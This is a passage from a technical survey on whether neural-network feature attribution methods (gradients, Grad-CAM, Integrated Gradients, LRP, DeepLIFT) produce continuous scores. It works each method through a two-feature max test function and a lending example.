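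The proof assumes a twice-differentiable loss, but ReLU networks are not twice differentiable everywhere. The results for ResNet-50, a ReLU network, therefore support the idea experimentally, but the theorem does not cover them. The benefit often did not extend to heatmaps made from a transformer's attention weights, which the usual softmax step makes sum to 1.

### A derivative that is zero almost everywhere

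The gradient is constant inside a linear region, so the derivative of the gradient attribution map is zero there. This derivative does not exist at a border where the gradient jumps. At P the derivative is zero, even though the jump is only 0.007 away.

A zero derivative does not show which way to move the input to change the scores. This was a problem for both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues, who searched for altered images by following derivatives. They replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and then confirmed the results on the original network.

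The replacement works because the slopes of a softplus network reflect both sides of a nearby kink. A softplus version of the test function, x2 + softplus(x1 − x2), has a gradient of about (0.73, 0.27) at P when β = 100. The scores become more equal as the input approaches the diagonal, whereas the exact gradient stays at (1, 0) until the input reaches it.

Wang and colleagues faced the same obstacle when they wanted to penalise curvature during training. They instead approximated the curvature of the training loss, which isn't zero because the function that converts the outputs to probabilities is smooth and curved.

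Gradient times input has a nonzero derivative inside a region, but that derivative misses the jump just as completely.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map shows where in the image the network detects a certain pattern. In VGG-16, each grid has 14 × 14 cells.

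The method first computes the slope of the class score y with respect to every cell of a feature map Aᵏ. The average of these slopes over the map's Z cells is the map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(cell)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aᵏ)

The feature maps of a ReLU network change continuously with the image, so the heatmap can jump only if the weights αₖ do. Whether they jump depends on the layers above the feature maps. Some networks, such as ResNets, average each feature map and pass the averages through a single linear layer. The weights are then constant, so the heatmap is continuous, though it still has corners where it is not differentiable.

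VGG-16 has further ReLU layers above its feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the Grad-CAM weights in such networks as a "partial linearization" of the layers above. These weights are piecewise constant and can jump when a neuron in those layers switches on or off.

A made-up network with two feature maps of two cells each shows the effect. Map 1 has the value a1 in its left cell, map 2 has the value a2 in its right cell, and the other cells are zero. The layers above return the larger of the two maps' totals. If (a1, a2) is (1.01, 1.00), the weights are (1, 0) and the heatmap is 1.01 on the left and 0 on the right. Changing (a1, a2) to (1.00, 1.01) changes the weights to (0, 1), and the heatmap becomes 0 on the left and 1.01 on the right.

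Grad-CAM's averaging does not prevent jumps in its heatmap, because it averages over the cells of one image. SmoothGrad averages over many slightly different images, which has a different effect. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM, multiplies the heatmap by a variant of the gradient called guided backpropagation, so its output can jump even in a ResNet.

### The case for piecewise-constant scores

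There is a serious argument that the jumps are correct rather than a defect. Within a linear region, the network computes w·x + b with fixed w and b, so it processes any two inputs in that region the same way. An explanation of the formula should then be the same for both inputs, and should change when the formula does.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, turn this idea into a requirement they call weak dependence. Within a region, the scores may depend on w and b but not on the input. The gradient satisfies it, while Integrated Gradients does not. Their example is a function equal to x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

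| Input | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs the formula is 3x1 + x2, so the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. However, Integrated Gradients ranks x2 higher at (1.5, 1.5) because it also includes the slopes along the path from the baseline. The function is discontinuous, so no ReLU network computes it exactly, but Integrated Gradients includes slopes from other regions in ReLU networks too.

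A map that satisfies weak dependence can be continuous only if it gives every input the same scores, which would make it useless. Its scores are constant within each region, so if they don't jump at the borders, neighbouring regions must have the same scores, and so must all the others.

Scores that are constant within a region also conflict with completeness. Their sum is constant too, but the output varies across the region unless all the slopes are zero. On the test function, no fixed pair of scores can add up to x1 throughout the region where x1 is larger.

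Srinivas and Fleuret proved a more general version, in which completeness only requires that one can recover the output from the scores and the input together. A linear function of d features has d weights and a bias, but the map returns only d scores. If the scores depend continuously on the weights and bias, some different linear functions must therefore receive the same scores. Without continuity, d scores could encode all d + 1 numbers. Any rule for recovering the output would give the same answer for two functions with the same scores, but two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region.

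The extra number is the bias, so this conflict disappears in networks without biases. On the test function, the gradient (1, 0) at P is enough to recover the output, as 1 · 1.01 + 0 · 1.00. For networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret propose full-gradients, which give scores to the biases as well as the input features:

f(x) = Σ (slope in xᵢ) · xᵢ + Σ (slope in bⱼ) · bⱼ

The full-gradient consists of the gradient with respect to the input features and, for each bias, the product of the bias and its gradient. For max(0, x − 10), it is (1, −10) at every x above 10. At x = 10.001, for example, 1 · 10.001 − 10 gives the correct output of 0.001. The full-gradient satisfies both weak dependence and the looser form of completeness, but it is still discontinuous at x = 10 because it is (0, 0) below that point.

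The weakness of the region argument is that the regions are small. The formula w·x + b is exact only up to the next border, and Hanin and Rolnick found that the nearest border is very close to a typical input. At P, the second partner's slope of zero holds only for the first $1,000 of a raise. An exact account of such a small region may be of little use to someone considering a larger change.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend gradients without relying on linear regions. They consider classifiers that are differentiable and features that vary continuously, and they define two kinds of faithfulness:

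- **Qualitative:** if a feature's score is positive, a small increase in the feature must raise the output; if it is negative, a small increase must lower it. They proved that such a score can never have the opposite sign to the gradient.
- **Quantitative:** the score times a small change in the feature must predict the change in output, with an error that shrinks faster than the change itself. They proved that only the gradient satisfies this.

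The quantitative result follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative. It is a convincing argument for the gradient if a score is supposed to predict the effect of small changes, but it gives no reason to prefer the gradient if the scores are supposed to divide the output among the features.

The same difference affects their experiments with logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. On three datasets, the gradient ranked the features exactly as the weights did, while SHAP's rankings had correlations of only 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27 with the weights. But SHAP's scores also depend on how unusual a feature's value is, so they should not always match the weights.

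Potyka and colleagues also argue that scores should be robust only when the model is, but even a differentiable model can have stable outputs and unstable gradients.

### Networks with smooth activations

Many current networks use activation functions other than ReLU. Vision transformers, for example, use GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU looks like ReLU with a rounded corner and a slight dip below zero. It has derivatives of every order, so a network built from GELU and other smooth operations has a continuous and differentiable gradient.

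Sarpong and Commey write that raw gradients fail both continuity and Lipschitz stability in practice. This is literally true for ReLU networks. For a smooth network, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is finite on any closed, bounded set of inputs, but it can be very large.

A GELU version of the test function makes this concrete:

x2 + GELU(100 · (x1 − x2)) / 100

The GELU version differs from max(x1, x2) by at most 0.0017. Its gradient is about (1.08, −0.08) at P and (−0.08, 1.08) at Q, which gives a ratio of about 165, compared with 141 for the ReLU version. Smoothing the function increased the change in scores between these two inputs because the slope of GELU rises above 1 on one side and falls below 0 on the other.

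The difference appears only at shorter distances, so a lender who records incomes to the nearest $1,000 would never notice it. The ratio for the GELU version never exceeds about 226, while the ratio for the ReLU version grows without limit as the inputs get closer.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) identifies what sets the size of the constant in a one-layer model H(w·x). The gradient is w · H′(w·x), so

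‖change in gradient‖ ≤ max |H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖change in input‖

The activation function determines max |H″|, which is about 0.8 for GELU, but training determines the weights. Because the length of the weight vector is squared, a neuron with weights ten times as large can have a gradient that changes a hundred times as fast. A smooth activation therefore does not guarantee that the gradient changes slowly. Similarly, Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the benefit of smoothing the activations in vision transformers unclear because those activations are already smooth.

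## Integrated Gradients

The gradient is the model's slope at a single point, so it jumps when that point crosses a kink. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A small change in the input moves this line only slightly, so the average often changes gradually even where the gradient jumps, but not when the line runs along a kink.

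### Averaging the slopes

With baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the first factor the "delta" and the integral the "cumulated gradients". The delta changes smoothly with the input, so any jump must come from the cumulated gradients. The delta only sets its size, which is why a feature close to its baseline value can't jump by much.

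Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to fix a different problem. The gradient can be zero at the input even though the feature changed the output between the baseline and the input. Their example is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Integrated Gradients multiplies this by the distance from the baseline, giving a score of 2 · 1/2 = 1, the full change in output.

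The averaging also removes some jumps. For the neuron max(0, x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10 at x = 10. For integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 and x above 10, the gradient is 0 on the first 10/x of the line and 1 on the rest, so the score is x · (1 − 10/x) = x − 10, which rises continuously from 0.

In both examples the line crosses the kink at a single point. As the input moves, the crossing point slides along the line, so the share of the line on each side changes gradually.

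### A line that never crosses the kink

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give a function for which this fails. It is f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| with baseline (0, 0), and its kink is the diagonal x1 = x2. They compare the inputs (1, 1 − ε/2) and (1, 1 + ε/2), which are a distance ε apart:

- At (1, 1 − ε/2), x1 is larger than x2 along the whole line from the baseline. The slope in x1 is 1 everywhere on it, so the first score is 1.
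- At (1, 1 + ε/2), x2 is larger along the whole line. The slope in x1 is −1 everywhere, so the first score is −1.

The first score changes by 2 no matter how small ε is. Lundstrom and colleagues present this as a failure of the Lipschitz property, but it also proves that the map is discontinuous. The output is only ε/2 at both inputs, yet the method assigns the two features large scores of opposite sign.

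The test function has the same problem because it equals (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|)/2. On the line from (0, 0) to P, x1 is greater than x2 everywhere except at the baseline, so the average slopes are (1, 0) and the scores are (1.01, 0). At Q the scores are (0, 1.01). The larger input again gets the whole score, and the ratio is the same, about 143. Averaging doesn't help here because the slopes are constant along each line.

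The scores don't exist on the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that for the input (1, 1), the partial derivatives of max(x1, x2) are undefined at every point of the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved completeness for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which includes the test function. But "almost everywhere" refers to the whole input space, so a function can meet this condition and still be non-differentiable along an entire line.

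Software still returns scores on the diagonal, but as with the plain gradient, they depend on which network computes the function. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies implementation invariance only where its scores are defined.

The jump comes from the straight-line path, not from the use of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues define a wider family of path methods, which add up slopes along other routes from the baseline to the input. One route raises x1 to its final value and then raises x2. On the test function, it gives the scores (x1, max(0, x2 − x1)), or (1.01, 0) at P and (1.00, 0.01) at Q. These scores are continuous, but they give nearly all the credit to whichever feature is raised first.

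### Networks without biases

Many networks behave like the test function. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input x of such a network by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. The gradient at αx is therefore the same as the gradient at x, so the average gradient along the line from zero to x is the gradient at x.

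Every kink in such a network lies on a surface made up of rays from the origin, so a line from the origin to an input either stays inside one linear region or runs along a border. When the input crosses a border, the whole line crosses with it, and each feature's score jumps unless the feature's slope doesn't change there or its value is zero.

Hesse and colleagues see the result as an advantage because Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations but takes only one in these networks, which makes it fast enough to use during training. They therefore recommend removing the biases, and found that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little. But the attributions for such a network get none of the smoothing that averaging gradients might have provided.

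Most networks have biases, so the equality is usually only approximate. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite theoretical and experimental work finding that Integrated Gradients and several other methods behave like gradient times input in deep ReLU networks. This fits the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, where Integrated Gradients was harder to disrupt than the plain gradient but still changed a lot.

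### When the scores are continuous

Lundstrom and colleagues also proved a positive result. Suppose the gradient of f has a finite Lipschitz constant L, the slope in feature i is never larger than M in absolute value, and the feature ranges over an interval of length r. Then

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(z)| ≤ (M + r·L/2) · ‖x − z‖

for any two inputs x and z. The proof splits the change in the score into two parts:

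1. The delta changes by at most ‖x − z‖. It multiplies an average slope of at most M, which gives the first term.
2. The average slope changes because the line moves. Both lines start at the baseline, so the points at position t are only t·‖x − z‖ apart, and their slopes differ by at most L·t·‖x − z‖. The average of t between 0 and 1 is 1/2, and the delta is at most r, which gives the second term.

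The same argument gives M + r·L for gradient times input, because that method takes all its slopes at the input, where the two lines are furthest apart. So averaging improves the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

The softplus version of the test function, x2 + softplus(x1 − x2) with β = 100, shows a gain of about this size. Gradient times input gives (0.74, 0.27) at P, and Integrated Gradients gives (0.63, 0.38). Each method's two scores swap at Q, so the ratios are about 66 for Gradient times input and 35 for Integrated Gradients.

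Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) derive a similar bound for a variant of the method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They note that the two Lipschitz constants are generally intractable for deep networks. So although the theorem guarantees that a network with smooth activations such as GELU has continuous scores, it seldom gives a computable limit on how fast they can change.

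The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, but many of them still have continuous scores. Each border between linear regions is part of an infinite flat surface (a straight line, if there are two features). A straight path that starts outside this surface can cross it at most once. If the baseline is not on any of these surfaces, the path from it to any input crosses finitely many borders and never runs along one. The crossing points move continuously with the input, so the scores change continuously too.

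Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) write in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that Integrated Gradients is always continuous. This is true of their example, exp(−x²), because the function has a single feature, so completeness fixes the only score at f(x) − f(x′), which is continuous whenever f is. It is also true for any number of features if the gradient is continuous, but the test function shows that it fails for some ReLU networks. Their main theorem, that no method can always be continuous and also offer recourse, does not depend on this claim.

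The scores are differentiable if the model has continuous second derivatives, which is a stronger condition than they need to be continuous. With one feature, the score has exactly as many derivatives as the model, so the score for max(0, x − 10) has a corner at x = 10. With several features, the scores of a ReLU network generally have corners even where they are continuous.

### Moving the baseline

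Moving the baseline off the kink turns the jump in the test function into a ramp. With baseline (b, 0) and input (1, 1 + d), where b is between 0 and 1 and d is at least 0, the line starts on the side where x1 is larger and ends on the other. It crosses the diagonal at t = b/(b + d). The slope in x1 is 1 before the crossing and 0 after it, so the first score is

(1 − b) · b/(b + d)

When d is slightly below 0, the input is on the other side of the diagonal, so the line never crosses it and the first score stays at 1 − b. As d rises above 0, the score falls, reaching half that value at d = b, so the ramp is about b wide.

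| Baseline | d just below 0 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

With baseline (0.1, 0), the scores are (0.91, 0) at P and (0.82, 0.09) at Q. The ratio falls from 143 to about 13 and stays bounded for closer pairs. With b = 0.01 the map is still continuous, but the ramp starts with a slope of −99, so in the lending example a $1,000 raise for the second partner halves the first partner's credit.

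The baseline (0.5, 0) gives a gentler ramp, but it compares the couple with one in which the first partner earns $50,000 and the second earns nothing, so the method credits the first partner only for income above $50,000. A lender would have little reason to choose this comparison for its meaning. A lender who wants to treat the partners alike would choose equal baseline incomes, but every such baseline lies on the diagonal and brings back the jump. With the baseline ($50,000, $50,000), for example, the scores are (0.51, 0) at P and (0, 0.51) at Q.

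Researchers usually choose baselines for reasons other than continuity. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image, or an all-zero vector for text. They consider an image of random noise equally valid, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Noise is the better choice for continuity, because a randomly drawn baseline has no chance of lying on any of the finitely many flat surfaces where the network has a kink, while an all-zero input lies on all of them if the network has no biases.

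A black baseline has another drawback, unrelated to continuity. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the difference between input and baseline is zero for every black pixel, so the method assigns zero attribution to the black feathers in a picture of a blackbird.

### Averaging over baselines

Averaging the scores over many baselines can combine the ramp with equal treatment of the features. Averaging over (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) gives (0.50, 0.41) at P and (0.41, 0.50) at Q, so the credit is almost even for nearly equal incomes and shifts towards the larger one as they move apart. The averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines.

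The choice of baselines still matters. A TensorFlow tutorial that Lundstrom and colleagues describe averages the results from a black baseline image and a white one. For the test function, with features between 0 and 1, the corresponding baselines are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both lie on the diagonal, and near (0.9, 0.9) the first score still jumps between about 0.4 and 0.

Erion and colleagues average over training examples instead. They argue that all-black and all-white images are unlike anything the network has learned from. Sarpong and Commey write that such expected-gradient methods enforce Lipschitz stability "in expectation". This is too strong for models with kinks. Suppose the baseline is (b, 0), with b drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average first score at (1, 1 + d) is then

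1/2 + d − d(1 + d) · ln((1 + d)/d)

This approaches 1/2 as d approaches 0, so the jump is gone. But the score changes by 3.7 times the change in the input between d = 0 and d = 0.01, by 8.2 times between 0 and 0.0001, and by 12.8 times between 0 and 0.000001. Like √z near z = 0, the map is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant, because some baselines lie arbitrarily close to the kink.

The growth is so slow that it would rarely matter in practice. With a fixed set of N training examples, none of them on an extended kink, the constant is finite, and each baseline contributes only 1/N of its own ramp. But using all N baselines takes N times as many gradients, so software usually draws a few at random, and the scores for one input can then differ between runs.

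### Jumps from the numerical calculation

Software usually approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues average the slope at m evenly spaced points and recommend an m between 20 and 300. In a ReLU network, the slope at each point is piecewise constant in the input, so the approximate score jumps whenever one of the points crosses a kink.

For max(0, x − 10) with baseline 0 and m = 100, no point exceeds 10 until x does. The last point then crosses 10, and the score jumps from 0 to 0.1, although the exact score has only begun to rise. The score jumps again at about x = 10.1, when the second-to-last point crosses. Each jump is about 10/m, or 0.5 with 20 points and 0.03 with 300. These jumps are far smaller than the one in gradient times input, but they make the computed map discontinuous even where the exact map is continuous.

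The algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) avoids the approximation by dividing the line into pieces on which the network is linear. The gradient is constant on each piece, so one gradient per piece gives the exact integral. On three CIFAR-10 networks, this took an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to increase m, the number of points in the approximation, until the scores add up to roughly the right total. When m was chosen this way for three networks, the approximate scores differed from the exact scores by 24%, 25% and 45% on average. Errors in individual scores can cancel out in the sum, so a correct total is weak evidence that the scores are right.

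It took an average of 137 to 269 points to get consistently within 5% of the exact scores, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which includes both ends of the line at half weight, took 92 to 223. Using more points makes the numerical jumps smaller but doesn't affect the jump in the test function, where all the points change sides at once.

### Weighting the path differently

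Myana and colleagues accept that averaging along the path leaves much of the gradient's irregularity in the scores, and they change how the method uses the gradient. At each step along the line, they divide the change in output among the features using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope in feature i. A larger τ makes the weights more equal and less sensitive to the slopes. They tested the method on eleven image networks, including transformers. On average it was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, and in some cases it was up to four orders of magnitude more stable than Integrated Gradients. Its scores on tests of fidelity to the model were about the same as those of the best alternatives.

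On the test function, this shrinks the jump without removing it. With τ = 3, a value that worked well for several of their networks, the scores are (0.59, 0.42) at P and (0.42, 0.59) at Q. As τ grows, the weights approach an even split. Because the weights are never zero, x2 gets about 42% of the credit at τ = 3 even in a two-feature model that returns x1 and ignores x2. The exact share depends on the scale of the slopes, but some of the gain in stability must come from spreading credit to features that did little.

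### Continuity in the model

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn study how the scores change when the model changes and the input stays fixed. They replace every ReLU in a network with softplus and increase the softplus parameter β, so that the outputs approach those of the original network. They prove that the scores also approach the original scores, provided that almost all of the line lies where the network is locally smooth and the softplus gradients converge. The smoothness condition excludes lines that run along a kink.

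| β | First score at P | First score at Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| ReLU | 1.01 | 0 |

Every softplus version has continuous scores, but their limit as β grows is discontinuous at the diagonal. The theorem applies to each input separately, and inputs closer to the diagonal need a larger β before their scores get close to the limit. At (1, 1), the softplus scores are (0.5, 0.5) for every β, but the test function's scores don't exist.

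Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe the result as "a sort of continuity", but it doesn't hold for every kind of approximation. Integrated Gradients scores, like the plain slope, can differ between two models with nearly the same outputs. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the scores are (1, −1) for sin(1000(x1 − x2))/1000 and (0, 0) for a model that always returns zero, so Integrated Gradients is not continuous in the model. The softplus result holds because the slopes converge along with the outputs.

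Continuity of this kind also helps to single out Integrated Gradients from other methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that it is the only method for analytic functions (roughly, those that a Taylor series describes around each point) with two properties:

- **A rule for products of powers.** Each feature receives credit in proportion to its exponent. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with a zero baseline, x1 gets 100/101 of the output and x2 gets 1/101. Shapley values would give each of them half.
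- **Continuity of Taylor approximations.** As one adds terms to the Taylor polynomial of f around the baseline, the scores for the polynomial approach the scores for f.

The proof uses the first property to determine the scores for each term of a Taylor polynomial, which is a sum of products of powers, and the second to extend them to f. But the second property makes sense only if the Taylor series converges everywhere between the baseline and the input. This is not true of all analytic functions, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat it as if it were. For softplus with β = 100, for example, the series around zero converges only within about 0.03 of zero.

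Three other sets of axioms also single out Integrated Gradients, using properties such as completeness, linearity and invariance to a feature's units. None includes continuity in the input, so a method can satisfy all of these axioms and still be discontinuous at the diagonal.

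## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output back through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. At each neuron, a fixed rule divides the score among the neurons that feed into it, so no step requires a derivative. On the test function, one LRP rule gives continuous scores, while another has the same jump as gradient times input. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes from the absence of derivatives that LRP does not suffer from discontinuous explanations, but this holds only for some rules.

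### The z-plus rule on the test function

The score that a neuron receives on the way back is its relevance. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, the basic rule passes the following amount to neuron j in the layer below:

(aⱼ·wⱼₖ / Σ aᵢ·wᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all neurons that feed k. The z-plus rule uses the same formula but counts only connections with positive weights. Under both rules, the shares add up to Rₖ, so the final scores add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a node must leave it.

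Their network for the test function has three hidden neurons:

- A = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- B = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- C = ReLU(x1 + x2)

The output is ReLU(A/2 + B/2 + C/2). At P, A is 0.01, B is 0 and C is 2.01, and the z-plus rule works as follows:

1. The output of 1.01 consists of 0.005 from A, nothing from B and 1.005 from C, so these are their relevances.
2. A has a positive weight for x1 and a negative one for x2. All of its 0.005 goes to x1.
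3. C has positive weights for both features and divides its 1.005 in proportion to their values, which gives 0.505 to x1 and 0.50 to x2.

The scores are (0.51, 0.50) at P and (0.50, 0.51) at Q. In general, they are (x1 − x2/2, x2/2) when x1 is larger and (x1/2, x2 − x1/2) when x2 is larger, which are also the Shapley values for a zero baseline. The two formulas agree on the diagonal, so the map is continuous. The map's ratio is 1.41 for this pair and no higher for any other pair, compared with 143 for gradient times input. The map is not differentiable, because an increase in x1 raises the first score by the full increase on one side of the diagonal and by half of it on the other.

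Deep Taylor decomposition gives the rule a theoretical justification. For each neuron, it looks for a nearby point where the neuron's relevance is zero, then credits each input with the slope times the distance between the input's value and its value at that point. For A, the search keeps x2 fixed and lowers x1 until the two are equal, so x1 gets all the credit. For C, the search lowers both features to zero together. Each neuron therefore has its own baseline, and A's baseline changes with the input.

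The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its output times a constant. In this network the constant is exactly 1/2 for every hidden neuron. For deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues argue only that this factor is approximately constant.

### LRP rules that jump

The basic rule also includes negative contributions. At P, A receives 1.01 from x1 and −1.00 from x2, a total of 0.01. Its relevance is only 0.005, but the basic rule multiplies it by 1.01/0.01 for x1 and by −1.00/0.01 for x2, which gives 0.505 and −0.50. Adding the shares from C gives scores of (1.01, 0) at P, compared with (0, 1.01) at Q.

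The same thing happens in every ReLU network without biases. The sum in the denominator equals the neuron's output, so it cancels the output contained in the neuron's relevance. Only the weights remain, and passing them backwards through active neurons computes the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

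One such adjustment, LRP-ε, adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. Sarpong and Commey list it as another method related to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. LRP-ε is continuous on the test function, because it multiplies the shares from A by d/(d + ε), where d is the difference between the features. But when ε is one millionth, the whole change happens within a strip about one millionth wide.

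LRP-γ multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), γ = 0 gives gradient times input and typically noisy explanations, while larger values give more robust ones. The test function shows the whole transition:

| γ | Scores at P | Ratio between P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | (1.010, 0) | 143 |
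| 0.01 | (0.759, 0.251) | 72 |
| 0.1 | (0.555, 0.455) | 14 |
| 1 | (0.515, 0.495) | 2.8 |
| no limit (z-plus) | (0.510, 0.500) | 1.4 |

The scores are continuous for every γ above zero, but for small γ they change almost as fast as if they jumped.

Even the z-plus rule can jump if the network has positive biases. One can compute the test function by adding a bias of 1 and subtracting it again later:

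D = ReLU(A + B + 1), output = ReLU(D/2 + C/2 − 1/2)

Near (1, 1), the bias keeps D active even though A and B are almost zero, and D receives about a third of the output. The z-plus rule gives nothing to biases, so D passes all its relevance to A if x1 is larger and to B if x2 is larger. The scores are (0.68, 0.33) at P and (0.33, 0.68) at Q, and each feature's score jumps by a third of the output at (1, 1).

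This can't happen if the inputs are never negative, no bias is positive and the output is a ReLU. A neuron's output then never exceeds the sum of its positive contributions, so its relevance goes to zero as that sum does. Montavon and colleagues recommend zero or negative biases to match the deep Taylor derivation, but this also ensures continuity.

Image networks often include max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, so a single such layer computes the test function. The original LRP used the winner-takes-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the largest value. Montavon and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the values. This rule is continuous and gives (0.508, 0.502) at P.

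### Different networks for the same function

The smaller network for the test function is ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). At P, the first neuron contributes 1.00 and the last contributes 0.01. The z-plus rule passes the 1.00 to x2 and the 0.01 to x1, so the scores are (0.01, 1.00) instead of (0.51, 0.50). In general the scores are (max(0, x1 − x2), x2), which is continuous too. But the partner with the higher income now gets only about 1% of the credit, and a lender could not find a reason for this in the model's outputs.

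The z-plus rule therefore fails implementation invariance, so it also fails continuity in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with other quantities, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. The chain rule guarantees that a gradient doesn't depend on the intermediate steps used to compute it.

The z-plus rule can even give most of the attribution to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, a network could return x1 by computing (x1 + 10·x2) − 10·x2. The rule follows only the positive branch, so at (1, 1) it gives 10/11 of the output to x2. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this problem on the image network VGG19, with a classifier connected to only one cell of an image grid. Adding a linear layer that left the function unchanged moved nearly all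 of the z-plus attribution to cells that were not connected to the classifier.

Transformers multiply attention weights by other values computed from the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that recent rules for such products also violate implementation invariance.

### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

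DeepLIFT compares every neuron's output with its output on a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline. For a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight times its change from the reference. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule multiplies these contributions by

change in output / change in input

For a single neuron with a bias of −10, this ratio rises gradually from zero at the point where the slope jumps to 1, so Rescale avoids the jump that gradient times input has there.

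It does not remove the jump in the test function. With a zero reference, A's input and output both change by 0.01 at P, so its multiplier is 1. B's output doesn't change, so its multiplier is 0. C's multiplier is 1. Each score is half the sum of the contributions, which gives (1.01 + 1.01)/2 = 1.01 for x1 and (−1.00 + 1.00)/2 = 0 for x2. At Q, A and B switch roles, so the scores are (0, 1.01).

A differs from the biased neuron in where its reference lies. The biased neuron's input is 10 units from its reference value when it reaches the kink, so a small change in output is a small fraction of the total change. A's reference value is 0, exactly at its kink, so the multiplier switches between 0 and 1 while the separate contributions of x1 and x2 stay close to 1 and −1. Moving the reference to (0.1, 0) turns the jump into a ramp, as it did for Integrated Gradients, and gives the same scores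 at P and Q.

### DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative contributions cancel inside a neuron. It averages the effect of the positive part with and without the negative part present, then averages the effect of the negative part with and without the positive part.

At P, the positive part of A's input is 1.01 and the negative part is −1.00. The positive part raises A by 1.01 on its own and by 0.01 once the negative part is present, an average of 0.51. The negative part has no effect on its own but lowers A by 1.00 once the positive part is present, an average of −0.50. The other neurons work the same way:

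| Neuron | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Half the total | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The final ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the calculation can skip it. The result is continuous and the same as for the z-plus rule. It also agrees with an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, in which RevealCancel gives each feature half of min(x1, x2). Since max(x1, x2) equals x1 + x2 − min(x1, x2), each feature's score for the maximum is its value minus half the minimum.

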